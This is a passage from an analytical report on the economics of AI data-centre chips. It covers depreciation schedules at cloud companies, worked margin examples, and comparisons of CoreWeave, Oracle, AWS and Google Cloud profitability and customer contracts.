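| 6 years | $6,667 | $4,283 | 30% |
| 5 years | $8,000 | $2,950 | 20% |
| 4 years | $10,000 | $950 | 7% |
| 3 years | $13,333 | −$2,384 | −17% |

The chip and its cash flows are the same in every row, and the margins exclude staff and software. The owner records $40,000 of depreciation in total whatever accounting life it chooses, so a longer life raises profit now and lowers it later. For a company whose servers are mostly new, the reduction can be many years away.

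### Accounting lives at six companies

Large cloud companies used to depreciate servers over three or four years and now use five or six (Cooper, 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). Cooper writes for The Footnotes Analyst, a site that explains financial reporting to investors. The table lists the main changes and how much each raised or lowered the company's costs in the first year it applied.

| Company | Change in server life | Start | Effect on that year's costs |
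|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4 to 5 years | January 2022 | −$3.6bn |
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | January 2024 | −$3.2bn |
| Amazon | 6 to 5 years, some equipment | January 2025 | +$1.4bn |
| Microsoft | 4 to 6 years | July 2022 | −$3.7bn (forecast) |
| Alphabet | 4 to 6 years | 2023 | – |
| Meta | 4 to 4.5, then 5 years | 2022 | – |
| Meta | to 5.5 years, most servers | January 2025 | −$2.9bn |
| Oracle | 4 to 5 years | June 2022 | −$0.43bn |
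| Oracle | 5 to 6 years | June 2024 | −$0.73bn |
| CoreWeave | 5 to 6 years | January 2023 | −$0.02bn |

The Amazon figures come from Hudson Labs. Amazon's 2022 saving includes networking equipment, whose useful life went from five years to six. *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) quotes Oracle's filings, and *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) covers CoreWeave. Microsoft's forecast is from Computer Weekly, and Meta's 2022 steps are from The Stack.

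None of these companies reports AI chips separately from other servers. Microsoft gives only a range of useful lives, two to six years, for servers and network equipment, so outsiders cannot tell which useful life it applies to its AI chips.

Amazon attributed the longer equipment lives to better hardware, software and data centre designs, and Microsoft credited software that ran its equipment more efficiently. theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, links the extensions to the variety of work that ageing servers could still do, such as hosting websites and analysing data. It also notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet had adopted six-year lives before the big wave of AI spending. The companies had years of experience with ordinary servers to support that estimate, but far less with AI chips.

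Amazon reversed part of its extension in January 2025, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. In late 2024 it had also decided to retire some equipment early, which meant charging the rest of its price over its shortened life. Clapham reports that the early retirements cost about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, and that Amazon expected a further $600 million in 2025. On the day Amazon shortened the life of some equipment, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years. The change added $2.59 billion to Meta's net income for 2025, or $1.00 a share.

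Clapham, who trains professional investors, thought these figures were inconsistent. Meta gained $2.9 billion by adding six months to the assumed life of its servers, while Amazon, which owns far more equipment, seemed likely to lose only about $1 billion by cutting a full year. This is partly because Amazon changed the assumed life of only some of its equipment, and partly because an extension has a larger effect on the yearly charge for older servers. A server with one year left on Meta's books now had eighteen months left, which cut its yearly charge by a third. Clapham also suspected that Amazon's early figures understated the lasting cost, and he seems to have been right. The extra depreciation rose from $217 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $392 million in the third, as Amazon bought more of the affected equipment.

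### Changes in 2026

The annual reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft filed in 2026 show no new change to the useful lives of their servers, according to Sean's comparison. CTech's *The AI spending surge has a catch* (2026) reports that Meta extended the useful life of some servers to seven years, but not those it uses for AI. Memory chips were scarce at the time, which gave companies more reason to keep old servers.

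Microsoft made the largest change that year. From July 2026 it spread the cost of its data centres and offices over 25 years instead of 15. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said on an earnings call that the change would hardly raise profit. Capital expenditure would change much more, because of how American accounting rules treat leases.

A company counts a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the building's useful life, which in practice often means at least three quarters. Microsoft includes finance leases in capital expenditure but leaves out operating leases. If a building's useful life is extended from 15 to 25 years, a 12-year lease covers 48% of it instead of 80%, so it becomes an operating lease. CFO Dive reports that extending useful lives lowered Microsoft's expected capital expenditure for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion. Microsoft had not changed what it planned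 to build or rent, so its 2026 guidance is not directly comparable with the $118 billion it spent in 2025.

### Burry's $176 billion

In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by depreciating their servers over longer periods. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

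Such a gap would arise, for example, if the companies bought $176 billion of servers in each of the three years and depreciated them over six years, but the servers lasted only three.

| Year | Charged over six years | Charged over three years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $29bn | $59bn | $29bn |
| 2027 | $59bn | $117bn | $59bn |
| 2028 | $88bn | $176bn | $88bn |

The shortfalls add up to $176 billion. The companies are buying much more than this. About 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure consists of servers and network equipment, according to the extract from its annual report on edgar.tools (2026). If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all spent that share of their roughly $730 billion in 2026 on such equipment, and the same amount in each of the next two years, a true life of a little over four years would produce Burry's total. A true life of three years would produce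 a shortfall about two and a half times as large. His estimate sounded extreme in 2025, but spending has grown so much that a fairly modest error in the accounting life would now produce it.

The gap also depends on growth. A company that buys $60 billion of servers every year charges $60 billion a year under either schedule. With a three-year life it depreciates three years' purchases at $20 billion each, and with a six-year life it depreciates six years' purchases at $10 billion each. So Burry's shortfall would stop growing once purchases levelled off, and if purchases were falling, the longer life would produce the higher charge.

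### The replies to Burry

Cooper does not think the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Under both American and international rules, an asset's useful life is the period over which its owner expects to use it. Two companies can therefore correctly depreciate the same model of server over different periods if one plans to replace it sooner.

This is a good defence against the charge of fraud, but it gives investors little reassurance, since a chip can lose money even if its useful life is estimated honestly.

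Cooper also points out that a company planning to sell its servers early should subtract the expected resale price before it calculates depreciation. If the reference chip's owner plans to sell it after three years for $20,000, the yearly charge is a third of the remaining $20,000, or $6,667, the same as it would be over six years with no resale value. But if the owner expects to sell it for only $10,000, the yearly charge rises to $10,000. Rajgopal notes that the market for used AI chips is thin and that its prices swing with shortages and gluts.

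Managers also have a reason not to exaggerate server lives, according to Cooper, because they eventually have to explain the correction, as Amazon did with its $920 million. But this pressure is limited, because companies often leave one-off losses on old equipment out of the adjusted profit they present to investors, as Cooper concedes, and managers report higher profits for years before the correction. Until Amazon's reversal in 2025, nearly every change in depreciation schedules had raised reported profit. Clapham wrote that even the most cautious finance chiefs felt pressure to follow competitors that lengthened their server lives.

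Another reply, made by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a New York conference in November 2026, is that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. The research firm Alpine Macro said in a note covered by Fortune (2025) that better software had made the five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. This helps A100 owners, but new software also speeds up newer chips, and the A100's rent depends on how it compares with them.

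### Weaknesses in the accounting rules

Cooper thinks the argument about useful lives distracts from two faults in the rules. The first concerns equipment whose parts wear out at different speeds. International rules require a company to depreciate each significant part over its own life, as an airline does with an aircraft's engines and body. American rules, which all six companies follow, don't require this.

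Suppose $28,000 of the reference chip's price is for the chip itself, which lasts four years, and $12,000 is for its share of the server and network, which last eight. Depreciating them separately would make annual depreciation $7,000 + $1,500 = $8,500 for the first four years, compared with $6,667 if the owner depreciates everything over six years. This would lower the first-year margin from 30% to 17%. Cooper accepts that, for this reason, companies may well record too little depreciation on AI equipment in its early years, even if they have all estimated honestly.

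Another fault of depreciation schedules is that when a company changes its estimate of how long an asset will last, it doesn't correct the profits it has already reported. It spreads the cost it hasn't yet charged against profit over the years it now expects the asset to remain in use.

Suppose the reference chip's owner starts with a six-year life and decides after three years that the chip will last only one more. The owner has charged $20,000 so far and must charge the remaining $20,000 in the fourth year. With a four-year life from the start, the charge would have been $10,000 a year. Reported profit is therefore $10,000 too high in total over the first three years and $10,000 too low in the fourth.

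Extending a chip's estimated life has the opposite effect. If the owner starts with four years and switches to six after two, it spreads the remaining $20,000 over four years at $5,000 a year, less than the $6,667 it would have charged under a six-year life from the start. In the third and fourth years, the chip therefore looks more profitable than it would have if the owner had used either estimate throughout. The boost fades as a company replaces its older servers, which may be why Amazon's saving from its 2024 extension fell from $897 million in the first quarter to $760 million in the third.

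The safeguard against overvalued equipment is weak. Rajgopal explains that under American rules a company writes equipment down only if the cash it expects from using and eventually selling the equipment is less than its book value. The company doesn't discount that cash for the time it takes to arrive. Suppose a chip has a book value of $20,000 and its owner expects it to earn $7,000 a year for three more years. The chip passes the test because $21,000 is more than $20,000. At a 10% required return, though, those earnings are worth only about $17,400 today. Companies also usually test groups of assets together, so profitable servers can offset chips that would fail on their own.

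Investors often use depreciation as a rough guide to what a company must spend to maintain its operations. Rajgopal says this works when technology and prices are stable, and neither is stable for AI chips. After six years, the reference chip's owner will have recorded $40,000 in depreciation. An equally capable chip may cost much less by then, but if customers insist on the latest generation, the owner may need something like the $75,000 Blackwell chip to keep them.

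### Equal charges and falling cash

Straight-line depreciation treats a server as equally valuable in its first and last years. Rajgopal says that, ideally, a company would charge depreciation in proportion to the value an asset produces. If rents fall as a chip ages, that means charging more in the early years.

American accounting rules allow methods that charge more of an asset's price in its early years, such as the sum-of-years-digits method. For a six-year life, the owner adds 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 to get 21, then charges 6/21 of the price in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth. For a $40,000 chip, the annual charge falls from about $11,400 to about $1,900.

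The next table applies both methods to the reference chip if its rent starts at $2.35 and falls by 18% a year.

| Year | Cash after power and space | Straight-line charge | Profit | Sum-of-years-digits charge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,950 | $6,667 | $4,283 | $11,429 | −$479 |
| 2 | $8,356 | $6,667 | $1,689 | $9,524 | −$1,168 |
| 3 | $6,229 | $6,667 | −$438 | $7,619 | −$1,390 |
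| 4 | $4,485 | $6,667 | −$2,182 | $5,714 | −$1,230 |
| 5 | $3,055 | $6,667 | −$3,612 | $3,810 | −$755 |
| 6 | $1,882 | $6,667 | −$4,785 | $1,905 | −$23 |

The owner loses about $5,000 over six years with either method. With straight-line depreciation, it reports a 30% margin in the first year and no loss until the third, while with the other method it reports a small loss every year. Someone deciding in the second year whether to buy more of these chips would wrongly conclude from the straight-line accounts that the purchase was worthwhile.

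Front-loaded depreciation misleads in the other direction if rents hold up. At a constant rent of $2.35, the chip earns a return of about 16% a year, but under sum-of-years-digits depreciation it would still show a loss in its first year and a profit of about $9,000 in its sixth. The better method therefore depends on what rents will do, and the rise in H100 rents in 2026 showed that they don't always decline smoothly. Most large buyers use the straight-line method, which suits a business with steady prices, such as the older cloud, better than one that has to earn most of its money while its chips are new.

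### How growth raises margins

A company that grows quickly has many new chips and few old ones. If chips earn most of their cash early, the new ones make the fleet look more profitable than any chip will be over its life.

The table shows straight-line depreciation as a share of the yearly cash a fleet has left after paying for power and space. Each chip costs $40,000 and the owner depreciates it over six years. The strong chip rents for $5.35 an hour when new, a little less than AWS charged for reserved H100s in October 2026, and its rent falls by a fifth each year. It earns about $100,000 over its life. The weak chip, from the previous table, earns about $35,000.

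| Yearly growth in chip purchases | Strong chips | Weak chips |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 29% | 79% |
| 50% | 31% | 85% |
| 25% | 34% | 95% |
| None | 40% | 114% |

These figures assume that purchases have grown at the same rate for at least six years and that each new batch earns what the previous batch earned when it was new. At 75% growth, nearly half the chips are in their first year, when they generate the most cash, but each one's depreciation charge is the same as an older chip's. When growth stops, the fleet ages, and depreciation takes a larger share of the cash each year until the mix of ages stabilizes.

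For the strong chips, this makes a good business look somewhat better than it is. The weak chips are more worrying. Each one loses money, yet a fleet of them growing by 75% a year would report an operating margin of 15% before staff and software costs. It would keep reporting a profit as long as purchases grew by more than about 17% a year. Once growth stopped, the margin would fall to −9%, even if nothing else about the business had changed.

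A similar lag is already visible at the hyperscalers. CTech reports that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose 70% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, while their depreciation rose 36.9%. They spent $133 billion that quarter but charged only $41.6 billion of depreciation against profit. Part of that difference will persist because buildings last for decades, but much of it will be charged within a few years.

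AWS's depreciation rose from 11% of its sales in the first quarter of 2024 to 15% a year later and 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Hudson Labs. Its operating margin was about the same at the end of the period as at the start because AWS reduced its other costs relative to sales.

Analysts expect total spending to level off soon. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $777 billion in 2026, slightly above the companies' own guidance, then at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion in each year from 2027 to 2030. If 60% of that went on equipment with a six-year life, yearly depreciation on the equipment would triple from about $190 billion in 2026 to about $580 billion in 2030, while total spending would rise by only about half. Revenue would have to keep growing quickly for years after spending levelled off to maintain margins.

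In spring 2026, analysts forecast that the four companies' yearly depreciation would pass $430 billion within five years, according to estimates collected by Visible Alpha and cited by CTech. The analysts expected lower spending at the time.

### Equipment that isn't in service yet

Depreciation starts when equipment is ready for use, so unfinished data centres don't yet reduce profit. At the end of 2025 Alphabet had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service, nearly a third of the value of all its property and equipment, up from $50.6 billion a year earlier. Amazon (2026) reported $71.7 billion of construction in progress, up from $46.6 billion, though its figure includes warehouses.

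If 60% of Alphabet's unfinished assets were servers with a six-year life and the rest were buildings with a 25-year life, they would add about $9 billion to its yearly depreciation once in use. The true figure is probably lower, because buildings take longer to finish than servers take to install and so make up more than 40% of the unfinished total.

AI chips waiting in a warehouse for electricity normally do not count as in service, so a delay costs their owner cash but adds no depreciation to its accounts. When a chip starts work after a year's wait, the owner can still spread its price over six years from that date, although rival chips are a year newer by then.

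## Are AI margins lower than ordinary cloud margins?

CoreWeave, which does little except rent out AI chips, kept less than 6 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 39 cents at AWS and 36 cents at Google Cloud. This suggests that AI has much lower margins than the older cloud business, but neither AWS nor Google Cloud publishes a separate profit for AI, so their AI margins could be either high or low.

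### Oracle's thin margin and its promise

Oracle rents servers full of Nvidia chips to OpenAI, Meta and other AI developers. In October 2025 The Information reported that these rentals earned a gross margin of about 16% over five quarters. Internal documents showed that in the three months to August 2025 they brought in about $900 million and cost about $775 million. That left about $125 million, or 14%, from which Oracle still had to pay its sales staff and managers.

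The following week Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told analysts that the AI data centre business would eventually earn a gross margin of 30% to 40%. The table shows what the reported and promised margins would mean for the owner of the reference chip, counting depreciation over six years as a direct cost. Oracle's figure probably includes most of its depreciation too, because the owner of the reference chip would keep 76% of the rent if depreciation were left out.

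| Gross margin | Rent per hour | Yearly return over six years |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | $1.92 | 7% |
| 30% | $2.36 | 16% |
| 40% | $2.75 | 25% |

At a 14% margin, the owner earns less than a typical cost of capital. At 30% or more, the chip is a good investment if the rent doesn't fall for six years. Even the promised margin is below what ordinary cloud computing earns. If Oracle's AI business spent about 9% of its revenue on sales and administration, as CoreWeave did in the second quarter of 2026, its operating margin would be 21% to 31%.

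Magouyrk explained the low starting point on an earnings call in December 2025. Oracle was building very quickly and most of the capacity was not yet open, he said, so the fastest way to improve margins was to open it sooner. A company that leases a data centre usually starts paying for the building before its first customer pays to use the chips. Computer Weekly covered the call in *Oracle expects to increase OCI margins by 30-40%*, but he was describing the level of the margin, not an increase.

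The documents' figures allow a rough estimate of how large these start-up costs would have to be. On revenue of $900 million, Oracle would have costs of $630 million at a 30% margin and $540 million at a 40% margin. Its costs were $775 million, so capacity that wasn't earning anything yet would have to account for $145 million to $235 million, or 19% to 30% of the total.

If each new site costs as much to run as a working one for three months before customers pay, Oracle's capacity would have to grow about 2.3 times a year for waiting sites to make up 19% of costs, and more than four times a year for them to make up 30%. CoreWeave's revenue grew 2.7 times in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the lower rate is possible for a company expanding fast. The higher rate is hard to believe, especially since a waiting site uses little electricity and the company doesn't depreciate its chips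 until they are ready for use. Start-up costs could therefore explain most of the gap between Oracle's margin and a 30% margin, but probably not the gap to 40%.

Oracle also has a way to raise its percentage margin without earning more from each site. Magouyrk said some customers bring their own hardware into Oracle's data centres. Suppose Oracle charges $100 for capacity that costs it $84, including $60 for chips. If the customer supplies the chips and the price falls by $60, Oracle charges $40 for something that costs it $24. It still makes $16, but its margin rises from 16% to 40%. Oracle would be better off because it would no longer have to pay for the chips, but the higher margin would not mean that renting out chips had become more profitable.

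Oracle can also limit its losses if a customer leaves. Magouyrk said it can wipe a server and hand it to another customer in less than an hour, but this protects Oracle only if another customer will pay a similar price.

### CoreWeave's margin with the chips included

CoreWeave's gross margin looked as high as a software company's in 2025, at more than 70%. That figure subtracts only "cost of revenue", which covers running its data centres. CoreWeave reports most of the cost of its chips separately, under "technology and infrastructure", along with its engineers' pay. Its results for the second quarter of 2026 give both lines, so outsiders can calculate the margin after the cost of the chips (CoreWeave, 2026).

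| | Second quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($m) | 1,212 | 2,078 | 2,575 |
| Cost of revenue ($m) | 313 | 716 | 879 |
| Technology and infrastructure ($m) | 670 | 1,273 | 1,507 |
| Gross margin without the second cost line | 74% | 66% | 66% |
| Gross margin with it | 19% | 4% | 7% |
| Operating margin | 2% | −7% | −2% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 16% | 1% | 5% |

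Counting all technology and infrastructure expense slightly understates the margin, because engineers' pay is not a direct cost. Subtracting only the $1,393 million of depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent charge for software and other intangible assets) instead gives a second-quarter margin of about 12%. Either way, CoreWeave's margin was below the 14% in Oracle's documents. The adjusted operating margin mainly excludes the shares CoreWeave gives its staff, which cost it $165 million in the quarter. Those shares are a real cost to shareholders, so the unadjusted margin is better for comparison with AWS.

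CoreWeave's margin fell in a year when its revenue more than doubled. Cost of revenue rose from 26% to 34% of revenue, which fits Magouyrk's explanation that companies pay for sites before the sites bring in revenue. The value of the sites and equipment CoreWeave held under operating leases doubled in the first half of 2026, from $8.2 billion to $16.6 billion, while revenue was only 24% higher in the second quarter than in the first.

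In the third quarter, CoreWeave earned $207 million of operating income on $3.66 billion of revenue, according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). That is a margin of 5.7%, and interest expense was four times operating income. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) puts the adjusted margin at 10.4%, double the second quarter's but down from 15.9% a year earlier.

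Much of the improvement came from higher prices. CoreWeave's managers said they raised prices by about 25% across their products in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, and that chips from the A100 and H100 generations rented for 30% to 50% more than in the second quarter. Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026) quotes Intrator as saying in August that the newest chips were "setting new highs".

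CoreWeave's forecasts can be used to check how much the higher prices contributed. In August it expected third-quarter revenue of $3.45 billion to $3.60 billion and adjusted operating income of $200 million to $260 million. Revenue beat the midpoint of its range by $136 million, and adjusted operating income beat its midpoint by $149 million. The extra revenue therefore came with no extra cost, as happens when a company charges more for the same chips. The forecast probably already included July's price increase, so higher prices probably contributed more to the quarter than the $149 million suggests.

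A thin margin makes profit very sensitive to price. If CoreWeave's average price had been 10% lower in the third quarter, the company would have lost $159 million instead of earning $207 million. The same cut at AWS would have lowered its margin from 39% to 32%.

CoreWeave expects its margin to keep rising. Its full-year 2026 forecast implies an adjusted operating margin of about 16% to 17% in the fourth quarter. Adding back sales and administrative expenses would put its gross margin, after counting the cost of chips, in the low to mid 20s. That is much higher than at the start of the year but still below the range Oracle has promised, even though capacity in the market is sold out.

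### Margins at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft

AI has not visibly lowered margins at the two largest clouds that publish their profits. The operating figures below come from *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026).

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS revenue | $33.0bn | $46.0bn |
| AWS operating income | $11.4bn | $17.8bn |
| AWS operating margin | 35% | 39% |
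| Google Cloud revenue | $15.2bn | $30.7bn |
| Google Cloud operating income | $3.6bn | $11.1bn |
| Google Cloud operating margin | 24% | 36% |

AWS's operating income rose by $6.4 billion on $13.0 billion of extra revenue, so it kept 49 cents of each additional dollar. Google Cloud kept 48 cents. A company adding a large, low-margin business to an older, more profitable one would normally keep less of each additional dollar.

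The AWS comparison may be too flattering. Amazon's operating income in the third quarter of 2025 included $4.3 billion of unusual costs, and Context.ph names legal and restructuring costs as the main burdens that quarter. If AWS bore about a third of the $4.3 billion, its margin without that share would have been the same as in 2026. AWS's margin was also 39.5% in the first quarter of 2025. The margin has therefore held up during the AI expansion, but the four-point rise does not show that AI raised it.

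Google Cloud's improvement is too large to doubt on those grounds. Alphabet reported an $8.7 billion paper loss on its investments in the third quarter of 2026, which Gerut says cut its earnings by 55 cents a share, but such losses are recorded below operating income and don't affect the cloud margin. Google Cloud also raised its share of the world market from 13% to 16%, so there doesn't seem to have been a trade-off between profit and growth.

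Microsoft reports Azure's profit only as part of a segment called Agents and Infrastructure, which earned $40.6 billion in operating income, up 24% from a year earlier. Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion, so a large part of that profit must come from the segment's other products.

Azure accounted for about three quarters of Microsoft's $14.6 billion of extra revenue, and the company's operating margin still rose slightly, from 49% to nearly 50%. This is weak evidence that Azure's new business was not losing money on a large scale. Microsoft would have needed big gains elsewhere to offset such losses, but cost cuts in other products could have provided some of them.

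### How much of the cloud margin comes from AI

AWS's overall margin is weak evidence about AI margins because AI is still a small part of the business. In October 2026 Jassy put the annual revenue of Amazon's AI business at more than $25 billion. AWS's total revenue was running at $184 billion a year, so AI made up about 14% of it.

If the rest of AWS earned a 40% margin, AI must have earned about 30% to produce the total of $17.8 billion. If the rest earned 44%, AI earned about 5%. Amazon doesn't publish the margin for the rest of AWS, so the total is consistent with either a good AI business or one like CoreWeave's.

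AI is probably a larger part of Google Cloud, whose revenue doubled in a year. If none of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 came from AI, and its ordinary services then grew by 40%, about as fast as AWS as a whole, those services would have brought in $21.3 billion a year later, leaving $9.4 billion for AI. If the ordinary services had earned a 40% margin, far above Google Cloud's 24% the year before, AI would still have earned a margin of about 27%. If they had earned 45%, AI's margin would have been 16%.

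These assumptions favour the ordinary business, so Google's AI margin was probably higher than the 4% to 7% that CoreWeave earned in the first half of 2026 after counting the cost of its chips. This may be partly because Alphabet does not count the cost of developing its general AI models as a Google Cloud expense. A cloud company that had to pay another firm for the models it sold would look less profitable.

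### Why the margins differ

Most of the margin gap between AWS and CoreWeave comes from depreciation, because CoreWeave needs far more equipment for each dollar of sales. Depreciation and amortisation equalled 54% of CoreWeave's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while depreciation equalled 19% of AWS's sales in the first quarter. Before those charges, the two companies' margins were close, at about 52% for CoreWeave and somewhat less than 60% for AWS. That comparison is slightly unfair to CoreWeave, which rents much of its space, while AWS owns many of its buildings.

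#### Chips of their own

Google rents out its own TPUs alongside Nvidia's chips, and Amazon does the same with its Trainium chips. On these chips, as on AWS's Graviton processors, the provider keeps the profit that an outside chip designer would otherwise make.

Suppose again that the chip itself accounts for $28,000 of the reference chip's $40,000 cost, and the server and network account for the rest. A cloud company designs an equally capable chip for $2 billion and pays $8,000 to have each one made. If it uses 500,000 of them, the design adds $4,000 to the cost of each, and the full cost with server and network falls from $40,000 to $24,000. At the same rent of $2.35 an hour, the operating margin rises from 30% to 48%.

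Customers may want a discount for using a chip that needs different software. If the company cuts the rent by a quarter, to $1.76, its margin is 31%, about the same as before. It needs to use about 100,000 chips before the savings cover the cost of the design. Neoclouds rarely need their own design at that scale, and many of their customers want Nvidia chips.

The published margins fit this explanation, since the two clouds with large chip programmes of their own have high margins and CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, does not. But the three companies differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence. Azure would be the best test, because it sells a similar range of services to AWS and has depended more on Nvidia, but Microsoft does not publish Azure's profit.

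#### Finished models instead of bare chips

A provider can also run AI models on its chips and sell the tokens. If the reference chip produces 8 million tokens in a busy hour and sells them for 50 cents per million, it brings in $4.00 an hour instead of $2.35. If the chip is busy for the same 70% of hours, the operating margin is 59%.

The provider keeps that extra profit only if the model is its own or free to use. If it has to pass 30% of the revenue to the model's developer, its margin falls back to 29%, no better than renting out the bare chip. This favours Google, which sells its own Gemini models, over a cloud that mostly resells models from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the large clouds publishes what it earns on tokens, so outsiders can't tell how big the difference is.

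#### Other services alongside AI

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argues that growth in AI workloads also increases the rest of AWS's business, because customers want to run AI near their data and applications, most of which are already on AWS. For example, a customer that spent $1 million on chips at a 10% margin and $500,000 on databases and storage at a 40% margin would give the provider a combined margin of 20%.

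AWS's sales grew 20% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to Amazon (2025), then 28% in the year to the first quarter of 2026 and 39% in the year to the third. At 20% growth, AWS would have taken in $39.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $6.4 billion less than it did. Jassy's figure for AI comes to about $6.3 billion a quarter, but Amazon was already selling some AI services in 2025, so AI can't account for all of the faster growth and other services must have sped up too.

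That is consistent with Garman's argument, but it would also happen if companies moved more of their ordinary computing to the cloud in 2026. Garman, who thinks AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, also has an interest in linking the two.

#### Costs that arrive later

The large clouds' 2026 margins are probably higher than they will be once growth slows, because depreciation lags behind revenue in a fast-growing business. AWS's capital expenditure in the third quarter was about twice Amazon's annual AI revenue, and little of it had affected that quarter's margin. But CoreWeave gets the same benefit from fast growth and still reports thin margins, so delayed depreciation alone can't explain why the large clouds do better.

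### The older cloud's advantages applied to AI

The factors that made ordinary cloud computing profitable apply very differently to a company that rents out only chips than to a large cloud provider that sells AI as part of a wider service.

| Cause of profit in the older cloud | Bare AI chips | AI services at a large cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Customers busy at different times | Weak: a few large customers take most of the capacity | Partly: many customers, but daily peaks |
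| Idle capacity sold again | No: the customer holds the whole chip | Partly: one chip handles many requests at once |
| Few companies large enough for the lowest costs | No: hundreds of providers | Partly: few can afford to design their own chips |
| Chips of their own | Rarely | Yes at Google and Amazon |
| Software available from one provider | No | Yes for Gemini, less so for models sold on several clouds |
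| Data costly to use elsewhere | Weak | Yes, if the data is already there |
| Software hard to move | Little between Nvidia chips | More for TPUs and Trainium |
| Profitable parent with little debt | No at the neoclouds | Yes, but with less spare cash than before |
| About a dollar of capital for each dollar of yearly sales | No: $2.80 for a new reference chip | No for new AI capacity |

Bare rental has almost none of these advantages, so its margin depends heavily on whether chips are scarce. A large cloud keeps several of them, although both businesses need more capital. At the end of June 2026, CoreWeave had $46.7 billion of property and equipment, or about $4.50 for each dollar of annualized second-quarter sales. AWS had about $1.20 in 2024. CoreWeave's figure should fall as sites open, since some of its equipment was not yet generating revenue.

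CoreWeave is also trying to weaken AWS's data advantage. In the second quarter of 2026 it introduced a private fibre link to other clouds, beginning with Google's, and software that gives its chips fast access to data stored elsewhere. It supports the software with a programme called Zero Egress Migration, which targets the fees that make data expensive to move. If customers can leave their data with AWS and rent chips from CoreWeave at little extra cost, Garman's reason for expecting their AI work to follow their data becomes much weaker.

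## Who has promised to pay for the capacity?

CoreWeave's margin was thin in the third quarter of 2026, but Global Data Center Hub reports that it had a backlog (revenue under signed contracts that it hadn't yet earned) of $132.5 billion. That is about nine years of revenue at the quarter's pace. How much of the backlog turns into cash depends on the contract terms and on whether the customers can pay.

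### From idle chips to unpaid bills

Large customers usually sign take-or-pay contracts, under which they pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it. If the reference chip's owner signs such a contract for five years at $1.70 an hour, the customer pays for all 8,760 hours each year, and the owner earns $11,300 a year after power and space. That is slightly more than the owner would earn at $2.35 an hour if customers paid for 70% of hours, and it gives a return of about 13% a year over the contract.

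If the customer then needs the chip for only half the hours, the owner still gets its $11,300, and the customer pays $3.40 for each hour it uses. If an owner rents by the hour at $2.35, its yearly cash would fall from $10,950 to $6,920 if the share of hours customers paid for dropped from 70% to 50%.

The owner now depends on the customer's finances instead. If the customer goes bankrupt after two years, the owner has earned $22,600 and has to rent the chip to someone else. In a market like that of spring 2026, at $2.35 an hour with 70% of hours paid for, it would lose almost nothing. In a glut, at $1.20 an hour and the same share of paid hours, it would earn about $3,900 a year and finish the five years $5,700 short of the purchase price. AI companies are most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, which is also when rents are low and the owner most needs the contract.

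A customer can also demand a lower price without going bankrupt. In the same glut, the owner would do as well by accepting 86 cents for every hour from its old customer as by looking for new ones. It could sue for the rest of the $1.70, but that threat gives it a lot of leverage over Microsoft and very little over a start-up that has run out of cash.

### Contract terms

AI labs usually rent large clusters for four or five years, but some commitments last much longer. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Some of its power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so it will have to find new chips for that power three times or pay for power it doesn't need.

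Prepayment protects the owner if a customer goes bankrupt. If the customer in the example had paid its last six months of rent when it signed, the owner could have kept $7,446, enough to turn its $5,700 shortfall into a small surplus. Microsoft agreed to prepay about 20% of its $9.7 billion contract with IREN. CoreWeave's customers paid it $2.1 billion in advance in the third quarter of 2026, more than its operating cash flow, and CoreWeave expected $9 billion in prepayments. Customers are willing to pay early when chips are scarce, so prepayments would probably shrink in a glut.

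An advance payment is also firmer than a promise to pay. *Cloud Commitment vs Deferred Revenue* (Sean, 2026) distinguishes future cloud spending that the provider has not yet invoiced from deferred revenue, a smaller amount that the provider has already billed or collected.

Delivery deadlines protect the customer. Microsoft can cancel its contract with IREN if IREN delivers late, and it has a similar right under its contract with Nebius. Late delivery is a danger when grid connections take years. An owner that misses its deadline can lose the customer after it has bought the chips, although during a shortage it could quickly find another customer.

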